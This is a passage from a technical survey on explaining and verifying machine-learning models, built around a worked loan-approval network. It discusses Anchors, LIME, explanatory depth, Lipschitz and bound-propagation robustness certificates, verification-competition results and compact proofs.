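People who are given only separate explanations combine them on their own. Buijsman cites a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues on wrong generalizations from Shapley explanations. The participants, who had no technical training, saw the explanations in a display like a spreadsheet. About 40 took part in moderated sessions, and 107 were crowd workers online. They became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested their understanding.

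A reader could easily make such a mistake with the loan network. Cal's debt of 15,000 euros has a Shapley value of −0.25, but a debt of that size lowers the output by half a point for an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros. Someone who saw only Cal's value might wrongly conclude that such a debt always lowers the output by a quarter of a point.

Careful researchers can make a similar mistake when they check a summary only on familiar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified a model by recording part of its attention mechanism's activity on 1,000 training sequences and keeping only the main directions of variation. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions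 as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplification, which made the model attend to a single earlier bracket, did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting and so made the original look more capable than it was.

The team repeated the test with models that completed Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to copy a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head left only 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, so testing on unfamiliar data does not always reveal a bad summary. The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component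 at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

The consumer group could be misled in the same way. If every applicant in its sample owed at most 20,000 euros, the rule "approve if income is at least debt + 1" would match every decision, so no test on the sample could reveal the rule's error. But the rule would approve someone with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 25,000, whom the network refuses with a score of −0.5.

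### Which level is harder to compute?

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that whether an explanation that holds for all inputs is harder to compute than an explanation of one output depends on the type of model and the question asked. The paper studies sufficient reasons. A set of features is sufficient for one output if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input. For an applicant with an income of 5,000 euros, income alone is sufficient, because the lender would refuse her even if she had no debt. For Ana, income and debt are sufficient only together.

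The table gives the level at which each task is harder for models with yes/no inputs, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | All inputs | Equal | Equal |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | All inputs | One output | One output |
| Decide whether a feature is in every sufficient set | Equal | Equal | All inputs |
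| Decide whether a feature is never needed in one | Equal | One output | One output |
| Count how often the decision survives when some features are fixed | Equal | Equal | Equal |

In a linear model, each feature's contribution to one output is its weight times its value, so a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient set for that output. No comparably fast method is known for finding the smallest set that works for all inputs. In trees and neural networks, one output can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets (those from which no feature can be dropped). The model as a whole has only one, so a program can find it by trying to drop each feature in turn, in any order. This is fast for trees, but for neural networks each check can take exponentially long in the worst case.

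Bassan and colleagues also prove that a feature belongs to the global set if and only if changing it alone would change the decision for at least one input. Ana's two counterfactuals, a debt of 20,000 euros or an income of 45,000, therefore prove that both features belong. Proving that a feature such as postcode does not belong is much harder, because the claim covers every possible applicant, and even 20 yes/no features have more than a million combinations. The global set may also be uninformative. For the loan network, it contains only income and debt and does not show the threshold.

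### When a few explanations are enough

A small sample can sometimes reveal the whole model. Suppose the consumer group has the scores and gradients of Ana, Ben and Cal, and knows that the network has a single layer of two ReLU units. Ben's score is 1 and his gradient is (1, −1), so the score near him must be x1 − x2 − 1. The same reasoning gives x1 − 3·x2 + 3 near Ana and −1 near Cal.

The score never jumps, so neighboring formulas must agree at their boundary. Ben's and Ana's agree where debt is 2, and Ben's and Cal's agree where income equals debt. Each unit has one straight boundary, so these two lines account for both units. Going from Ben's formula to Ana's adds −2·(x2 − 2), and crossing the same line elsewhere must have the same effect. For applicants with debts above both 20,000 euros and their income, the score is therefore

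−1 − 2·(x2 − 2) = 3 − 2·x2

This is correct, although nobody in the sample belonged to that group. The three scores alone would not have been enough, because the altered network with a threshold of 15,000 euros produces the same scores. But its gradient for Ana's debt is −2 instead of −3.

Without knowing the architecture, the group could not rule out a further penalty, such as one for debts above 50,000 euros. Combining explanations therefore works if the method keeps different behaviors separate instead of averaging them and the sample covers every kind of behavior. An incomplete sample can also be enough if a known limit on the model's complexity lets researchers infer the behavior it misses, as in Günther and colleagues' theorems.

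The addition study's 10,000 prompts covered every sum in the chosen range. No sample of ordinary text covers every possible input, and nobody has shown a limit on a large language model's complexity that is tight enough to infer how the model handles the rest. An explanation of the model built from its outputs is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing on prompts unlike the ones it came from.

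## How does generality trade against simplicity at each level?

An explanation can rarely hold for many inputs, match the model's outputs closely and be short all at once. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) calls these qualities broadness, fidelity and simplicity, and treats them as separate. It points out that philosophical accounts of good explanations leave out fidelity because they assume the explanations are true. That assumption often fails in machine learning, where many explanations only approximate the model.

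### Measuring the three qualities

Generality and fidelity can both be written as probabilities. For a rule E and a randomly drawn input x,

generality = P(E applies to x)

fidelity = P(E gives the model's output for x, given that E applies)

Both depend on how the inputs are distributed. The figures below assume that applicants are spread evenly over all combinations of income and debt from 0 to 50,000 euros. In units of 10,000 euros, these combinations form a square with sides of 5.

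Simplicity is harder to measure than generality. Researchers usually count something, such as the conditions in a rule or the leaves of a decision tree. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this parsimony and treats it as a stand-in for understanding, which only tests with people can measure. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once. The number of values each variable can take also matters, since five variables with four values each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

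The three qualities conflict because every model has a shortest exact description. Any shorter description must be wrong about some inputs or leave some out. The conflict disappears only if the exact description is short enough to use, as it arguably is for the loan network.

### Shortening the loan rule

The exact rule for the network's decisions has two clauses, and there are several ways to shorten it.

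| Rule | Clauses | Generality | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is at least debt + 1 and at least 3 × debt − 3 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Approve if income is at least debt + 1 | 1 | 100% | 94.7% |
| Approve if income is at least 3 × debt − 3 | 1 | 100% | 90.0% |
| The "debt + 1" rule, for debts up to 2 only | 1, plus a limit | 40% | 100% |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 100% | 73.3% |

The "debt + 1" rule approves 32% of the square and the network approves 26.7%. They disagree on 5.3% of the square, and in every case the rule wrongly approves someone with a debt above 20,000 euros. The network refuses two thirds of the applicants above that threshold whom the rule approves. The rule's fidelity is still 94.7% because that figure averages over many easy cases, and even "refuse everyone" scores 73.3%.

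The share of decisions the rule matches also depends on who applies. If nine in ten applicants owed at most 20,000 euros, and applicants were otherwise spread evenly, the same rule would match 99.1% of decisions overall, but it would match no more of the decisions about people with large debts.

Surrogate trees involve the same choice, with simplicity measured by the number of questions. The best one-question tree approves anyone with a debt of at most 15,000 euros and matches 82.3% of the network's decisions. A two-question tree that approves anyone with an income of at least 20,000 and a debt of at most 20,000 matches 93.3%. Each further question can improve the match, but no finite tree is exact, because a tree that tests one feature at a time can only follow the network's slanted boundary in steps. The "debt + 1" rule has only one clause and does better than the two-question tree, but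 its clause requires some arithmetic, so counting clauses depends on what counts as a single clause.

### Rules for a single refusal

At the output level, a rule has to cover only the case it explains, and the question is how many others it also covers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that finds such rules with only black-box access. An anchor is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the output, whatever the other features are. Its precision is the share of covered inputs that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions:

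prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)

cov(A) = P(z meets A)

The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision very probably reaches a threshold, usually 0.95. It starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it queries the model on random variations of the input being explained until it has estimated the candidate rules' precision with enough confidence, and it keeps the most promising candidates.

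For Ana, whose income is 3 and debt is 2.5, the square gives these figures.

| Rule for Ana's refusal | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Income at most 3 and debt at least 2.5 | 30% | 100% |
| Income below 4.5 and debt at least 2.5 | 45% | 100% |
| Debt at least 2.5 | 50% | 99.7% |
| Debt at least 2 | 60% | 95.6% |
| Income at most 3 | 60% | 86.7% |

If the lender requires certainty, Ana's rule needs both features. If it accepts 95%, "debt at least 2" is enough, and this rule is shorter and more general. Dropping a condition can never reduce coverage, so at this level simplicity and generality usually increase together, while fidelity falls. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, therefore looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, using length as a proxy for the reader's effort. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default Anchors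 software also minimizes length instead of maximizing coverage directly.

Precise rules can be very narrow on real models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three datasets (income, repeat offending and loans), with three types of model for each. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%. Average coverage was 28.6% for a simple model of loans but only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted repeat offending. On all three datasets, the rules for the neural network covered the fewest cases. Rules also get longer near a decision boundary. For one man whom a model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the rule had nine conditions, including his age group, race and occupation. It was precise, but a reader could learn little about the model from it except that he was a borderline case.

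Other rule-finding methods balance coverage and precision differently. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared its own rules with those of Anchors and PyXAI. For LightGBM, the most complex type of model tested, its rules covered more cases than Anchors' on every dataset where the comparison was possible. However, its rules did not have to meet a minimum precision, and on most datasets their precision was only 0.8 to 0.9. PyXAI's rules were almost always perfectly precise, but for random forests, one kind covered far fewer cases.

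### The width of a local formula

LIME's kernel width σ controls generality by setting how far from Ana a sample can be and still count. With narrow sampling, Ana's formula is x1 − 3·x2 + 3, which is exact only in her region of the network, 18% of the square. Outside that region, the formula can be badly wrong. For example, it gives Ben a score of 3, when his real score is 1.

The formula from the wider sampling gives Ben 1.31 and Cal −0.88, close to their real scores of 1 and −1. But it is less accurate near Ana, wrongly predicting a refusal for her at a debt of 20,000 euros. The two formulas are equally simple, so widening the kernel trades fidelity near Ana for fidelity farther away. Neither formula specifies where it holds, whereas an anchor's conditions specify exactly whom it covers. Ribeiro and colleagues, who also created LIME, call this problem with LIME "unclear coverage".

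### Averaging one measure over all inputs

The two levels can also be compared on a single scale. Koriche and Bounia define the relevance of a set of features for one output as the probability that another input with the same values for those features gets the same output. The set's relevance for the whole model is the average of this probability over all inputs. The figures for the loan network are below.

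| Features known | Ana | Ben | Cal | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 90% | 60% | 50% | 78.0% |
| Income | 60% | 40% | 100% | 68.5% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If an explanation of the whole network can name only one feature, it should name debt. But debt doesn't help explain why Cal was refused, because his low income alone guarantees refusal. An output-level explanation can name a different feature for each applicant, so it can be more faithful than a whole-network explanation of the same length, but readers must check it before applying it to another applicant.

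The averages are also easier to optimize than the individual figures. For a single output of a neural network, it is computationally hard to find a highly relevant set of features that is even close in size to the smallest one. Koriche and Bounia's method finds a nearly optimal set of at most k features for the whole model, using only black-box queries. Its running time grows moderately with the number of features but exponentially with k, which matters less if people cannot use more than five features. The method assumes that features vary independently, but features such as income and debt usually don't.

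### Explanatory depth

The quality of an explanation depends on more than how many conditions it has. Buijsman's account of explanatory depth has four criteria: abstraction, specificity, breadth and accuracy. It builds on Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), who held that a generalization explains better if it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Blanchard and colleagues later distinguished two ways to do this: applying to a wider range of cases (breadth) and being right about more of them (accuracy).

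In the standard example of abstraction, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was red" explains the peck better than "the card was scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too. Blanchard calls one variable more abstract than another if its actual value follows from the other's, but not the reverse. By this definition, "her debt was above 20,000 euros" is more abstract than "her debt was 25,000 euros".

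An explanation can be too abstract. If we defined "stimulating" to mean red, edible or a tickle on the chin, we could explain that the pigeon pecked because something stimulated it. This explanation covers every peck, but it includes food and tickling, which had nothing to do with this peck. The requirement of specificity excludes such irrelevant variables. For example, an applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 25,000 fails only the second clause of the loan rule. "You failed at least one of our two tests" is true of everyone the lender refuses, but "your income was too low for a debt above 20,000 euros" better explains this refusal.

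For Buijsman, an explanation's breadth includes whether it applies to other models. One image classifier recognized the tench, a fish popular with anglers, by the fingers holding it. Fingers and tench often appeared together in the training photographs, so relying on fingers was an easy way to improve accuracy. The same kind of explanation can account for a hiring model that rejects women.

These criteria show why a complete list of inputs and outputs explains so little. For the loan network, a list of every combination of whole-euro income and debt up to 50,000 euros would have about 2.5 billion lines. Over that range it would be perfectly general and faithful. But each line covers one exact income and debt, so the list has no abstraction, and it gives no information about any other model. Anyone wanting to know how the lender treats debt would have to find the pattern themselves. Buijsman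 concludes that a small decision tree may explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one. He does not say how much accuracy to give up for more abstraction, and he presents his criteria as theoretical guidelines that need testing with users.

In *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) try to define the right degree of abstraction precisely, using the length of the shortest program that produces an object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string that repeats "0001" 250 times has low complexity, while a random string of 1,000 digits needs a program about as long as itself. Lemeire and Buijsman measure the complexity of the program that decides which cases an explanation covers. Merging red and yellow into one variable, "redow", doesn't shorten this program, because it still has to test for both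 colors. "Brightly colored" is a better variable because the program only has to test a single brightness value.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Lemeire and Buijsman use it to compare explanations instead of scoring them. Its value also varies with the choice of programming language, by at most a constant. For rules as short as the loan network's, that difference could easily determine which rule counts as simpler.

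### Choosing among imperfect explanations

Buijsman also discusses Watson and Floridi's formal framework, which treats explanation as a game between two players. Alice wants to know why a model gave a certain output, and Bob, who can query the model, offers her simpler models of it. Watson and Floridi score each of Bob's models in three ways. Accuracy is how well Bob's model matches the original. Simplicity is how well Alice can predict what Bob's model will do, so it depends on her rather than on the number of terms in the model. Relevance is how much the explanation helps her decide what to do next.

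Relevance matters because a short and accurate explanation can still leave out what someone needs to know. In Watson and Floridi's example, a bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy. It could truthfully tell a poor Black applicant that it refused her because of her finances. Naming her race would be just as accurate and simple, and only that explanation would show her that she might have grounds to sue.

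An explanation is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Watson and Floridi prove that the players will almost certainly reach such a frontier under certain conditions, including that Alice is perfectly rational. The idea also applies to Ana's rules. "Income below 4.5 and debt at least 2.5" has as many conditions as "income at most 3 and debt at least 2.5" and is just as precise, but covers more people, so there is no reason to use the narrower rule. Choosing between the wider rule and "debt at least 2.5" depends on whether gaining 0.3 percentage points of precision justifies a second condition. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes a fast automated search for such frontiers, so that users can make this choice themselves. The search guarantees only local optimality,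 which is a weaker guarantee than earlier methods provide.

### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model everywhere, one could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and someone who cannot tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

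This is a good argument against surrogates that claim to cover every input. It is weaker against a rule such as "income at most 3 and debt at least 2.5", which is right about everyone it covers but could not replace the network because it does not apply to 70% of the square. Knowing where the errors are also matters. The "debt + 1" rule is wrong about 5.3% of applicants, but someone who knows that all of them owe more than 20,000 euros can safely use it for anyone who owes 20,000 or less.

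Rudin's second objection is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

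Her alternative is to use models that people can read. She argues that this doesn't usually reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposal to ban black-box models from high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

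Accuracy in this dispute means predicting facts about the world, such as who is rearrested, not fidelity to another model. If a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, nobody needs to trade fidelity for simplicity. In *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that interpretable models are preferable in such cases, but he notes that many developers think deep networks have a significant advantage in tasks such as translation and image recognition.

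For those tasks, Fleisher defends simplified explanations by comparing them to idealized models in science. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact. The van der Waals equation accounts for their interactions and is more accurate, but students still come to understand something about gases by learning the ideal gas law. Similarly, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food.

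Fleisher identifies three benefits that distinguish a useful idealization from a mistake. A useful idealization makes the model simple enough to grasp, flags factors that make little difference by setting them to zero, and draws attention to the pattern people care about. He argues that LIME does all three. For example, when LIME grays out the background of a photograph, it treats the background as having no influence, which is strictly false but shows that the background matters little. So an explanation can provide real understanding even if it is imperfectly faithful and works differently from the original model.

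This answers the claim that simplified explanations are misleading in principle, but it does not show that any particular one is sound. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, but people who read a LIME explanation usually do not know where its formula fails. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare for now. The "debt + 1" rule is a fair analogue of the ideal gas law if the lender also states the rule's limit of 20,000 euros; otherwise, it is closer to what Rudin objects to.

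### Do people do better with simpler explanations?

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted what a model would do in new cases and could answer "I don't know". The results below are for a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

| Explanations seen | Share of cases answered | Share of answers correct | Seconds per prediction |
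|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 13.0 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 10.5 |

Out of 100 cases, a student with one LIME explanation would get about 61 right and 28 wrong and skip 11. A student with one anchor would get 43 right and none wrong and skip 57. Anchors were clearly faster and made the students more cautious, which is valuable if a wrong answer would do serious harm. But after two explanations, the students with LIME answered more cases than those with anchors and were slightly more accurate. For a model of repeat offending, about 98% of answers were correct after one explanation of either kind, but after a second, accuracy fell to 72.9% with LIME and 95.8% with anchors. With so few participants, the differences in speed and caution are more convincing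 than any single accuracy figure.

Buijsman also cites studies by Lim and colleagues in which users who saw decision rules most accurately predicted a system's behavior. But the rules in the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues did not improve predictions. A typical rule was that the system would have advised a normal dose if the patient had drunk at most one unit of alcohol. Such a rule is simple, but it covers a single decision, so on Buijsman's account it lacks depth.

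The largest of these studies tested the simplicity of whole models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York City with the help of a linear model. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw a model with either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. All four versions made the same predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

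People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its outputs best. But they did not follow its advice significantly more than the other groups did, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

The researchers suspected information overload. In the fourth experiment, they pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. In an unplanned reanalysis of the first two experiments, which is weaker evidence than the main results, the group that saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices. The eight weights were a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of a linear model far simpler than any neural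 network in practical use, yet they seem to have been too much for many people to use.

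## How can the architecture and parameters guarantee something about outputs?

An engineer can use a model's architecture and parameters to prove that an output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the original. This proof is called a robustness certificate. For example, it could show that Ben would still be approved after any small change to his income and debt. People can rely on such a proof even if they cannot follow the model itself.

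### One bound for every applicant

Suppose the score never changes by more than L points per unit of change in the input. Then for any two applicants x and x′,

|score(x) − score(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

where the double bars mean straight-line distance. The smallest L for which this holds is the network's Lipschitz constant. Ben scores 1 and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0, so his margin m is 1. The lender would refuse him only if his score fell by more than 1, and that cannot happen unless his figures move by more than 1/L. In general, a decision with margin m is safe within a distance of m/L.

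An engineer can find a valid L by multiplying together one number for each layer. For a weight matrix W, that number is the spectral norm, the most that W can stretch a change passing through it. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. The loan network's first layer has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), so the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is (3 + √5)/2 and the norm is 1.618. ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so it counts as 1. The output weights, 1 and −2, have a norm of √5 = 2.236. The product is 3.618, which guarantees that Ben stays approved if his inputs change by less than 0.276, or about 2,760 euros.

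That figure is too cautious for two reasons. First, the product assumes that the change the first layer stretches most is also the one the output layer stretches most, which is false here. The steepest slope anywhere in the network is (1, −3), with a length of √10. Second, Ben is far from the region where the slope is that steep.

| Source of L | L | Distance within which Ben's approval is safe |
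|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' norms | 3.618 | 0.276 |
| Steepest slope anywhere in the network | 3.162 | 0.316 |
| Slope in Ben's own region | 1.414 | 0.707 (exact) |

A single L for all inputs is simple to use, because one division certifies any applicant. But L must allow for the steepest part of the network, even for applicants far from that part. Ana is in the steepest part, so for her √10 gives the exact distance to an approval, about 4,740 euros.

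The product of norms also depends on how the network computes its scores. For the rescaled loan network, which gives every applicant the same score as the original, the product rises to 6.02 and Ben's certified distance shrinks to 0.166.

With several classes, one class's score can rise while another's falls, so *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) divides the margin by L·√2. It points out that a large margin does not show robustness unless L is known. For example, multiplying the loan network's output weights and bias by 10 would raise Ben's margin to 10, but L would also grow tenfold. Developers can build networks with a small L, but unless training also widens the margins, the certificates are "correct but close to zero".

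*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts certificates with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs but offers no formal guarantee. However, a certificate depends on L, and an L that is too small would certify too large a distance. This can happen because software can only approximate spectral norms, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) notes that some methods approach them from below. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a program that avoids this problem by computing safe upper bounds once, after training. The program's code comes with a machine-checked proof.

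### Following a box of inputs

An engineer can get a tighter guarantee by looking only at inputs near one applicant. Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the network. If Ben's income and debt could each be off by 2,000 euros, the limits are

income: 2.8 to 3.2, debt: 0.8 to 1.2

h1: 1.6 to 2.4, h2: 0

score: 0.6 to 1.4

The lowest score is above 0, so the lender would approve every applicant in this box.

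These limits are exact because the loan network is monotone, so the applicant with the lowest income and the highest debt has the worst value of both hidden units. In most networks, no single input gives every hidden unit its worst value. Suppose the lender rewarded debt above 20,000 euros, so that the score was h1 + 2·h2 − 1, and consider applicants who earn 35,000 euros and owe between 10,000 and 30,000. Then h1 lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and h2 between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives a lowest score of −0.5, but the true minimum is 0.5. No applicant can score −0.5, because that score combines the h1 of someone who owes 30,000 euros with the h2 of someone who owes at most 20,000.

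Linear bound propagation avoids this error by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. ReLU(x2 − 2) is never less than half of x2 − 2, so

score ≥ (3.5 − x2) + 2·½·(x2 − 2) − 1 = 0.5

Debt cancels out and the bound is exact. A line with a slope of 0 would also be valid but would give −0.5 again, so software searches for good slopes. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a center plus a list of directions in which a point can move. Quantities that depend on debt share a direction, so their changes can cancel.

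If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem, here by treating debts up to 20,000 euros and larger debts separately. The score is 2.5 − x2 in the first case and x2 − 1.5 in the second, and neither falls below 0.5. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier bounds the output and, if the result is inconclusive, splits on a hidden unit or divides the box of inputs and tries again. Given enough time, it can settle any such question about a ReLU network by reaching the linear regions described earlier, but fifty undecided units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion.

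*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the general task as showing that no input in a given set leads to an unsafe output. The task is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning they should never confirm a false claim but may fail to prove a true one.

### Which networks can verifiers handle?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on the same problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

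| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes VGGNet16 problems that range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. The transformers have only two or three layers, but their attention operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The designers of the transformer problems also removed most images that were easy to attack or easy to certify. A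 lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it lost points for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Guarantees also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One of them classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0% as correct under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six, 2,994 of 60,000 problems were undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

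Verifiers can have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second and had none. The organizers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers model exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. The difference can matter for inputs very close to a decision boundary.

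Guarantees are much harder to obtain for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model must try every sequence. It also argues that giving a transformer a small Lipschitz constant would reduce its ability too much to justify the weak certificate that results.

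### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee without using a network's architecture or parameters. It replaces the network's decision with a vote: software adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer out of two has probability p, the vote cannot change within a distance of

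σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

With a σ of 5,000 euros, the loan network approves 91.8% of Ben's noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.918) is 1.39, so the vote is safe within about 7,000 euros, close to the network's own exact safe distance of 7,070 euros. The two distances are close because the bound's worst case is a straight decision boundary, and the boundary near Ben is almost straight. In practice, the lender has to estimate p from a sample. If the network approved 9,180 of 10,000 copies, the lender could be 99.9% confident that the vote is safe within about 6,700 euros.

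The method works on any network that the lender can run thousands of times per decision. But the guarantee covers only the vote, and the original network may decide differently for applicants near the boundary.

### Provably sufficient reasons

A robustness certificate allows small changes to every feature, whereas a sufficient reason fixes some features and lets the others take any value. A program can find a provably sufficient reason by starting with every feature fixed at its actual value and freeing them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the decision could now change, and if so, it fixes that feature again.

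The lender refused the applicant with an income of 20,000 euros and a debt of 30,000. If incomes and debts range from 0 to 50,000, then with her debt fixed and her income free, her score is at most (5 − 3) − 2·1 − 1 = −1. She would be refused at any income in that range, so the program leaves her income free. If her debt were free too, some applicants would be approved, so the program fixes it again. Her debt of 30,000 euros is therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal. The proof depends on the assumed range, since the lender would approve someone with the same debt and an income of 60,000.

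These sufficient reasons allow no exceptions, unlike anchors and the relevance measure from Koriche and Bounia. Cal's income had a relevance of 100% because the one exception, a debt of exactly zero, has a probability of zero. A verifier would still find that exception, because someone with Cal's income and no debt scores 0 and gets the loan. Cal's sufficient reason must therefore include his debt.

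The cost is one verification problem per feature, each of which may be hard. For a VGGNet16 image, that would mean 150,528 problems.

### Compact proofs

The methods described so far use general rules that apply to any network with the same kinds of operation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a particular network's mechanism could shorten a proof about all its inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head and each from a different random starting point, to name the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

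The team first figured out how the networks worked. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They then wrote 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some value b, and measured a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations it takes to compute b. The longest proof runs the network on every sequence. A "cubic" proof separates the network into the part that directs attention, the part that copies, and a direct path that bypasses both. The team proved that the network must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences made from at most three of its numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The "sub-cubic" proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group sufficiently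 small numbers together and assume the worst case for how the network copies them.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention pattern and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper bound on attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

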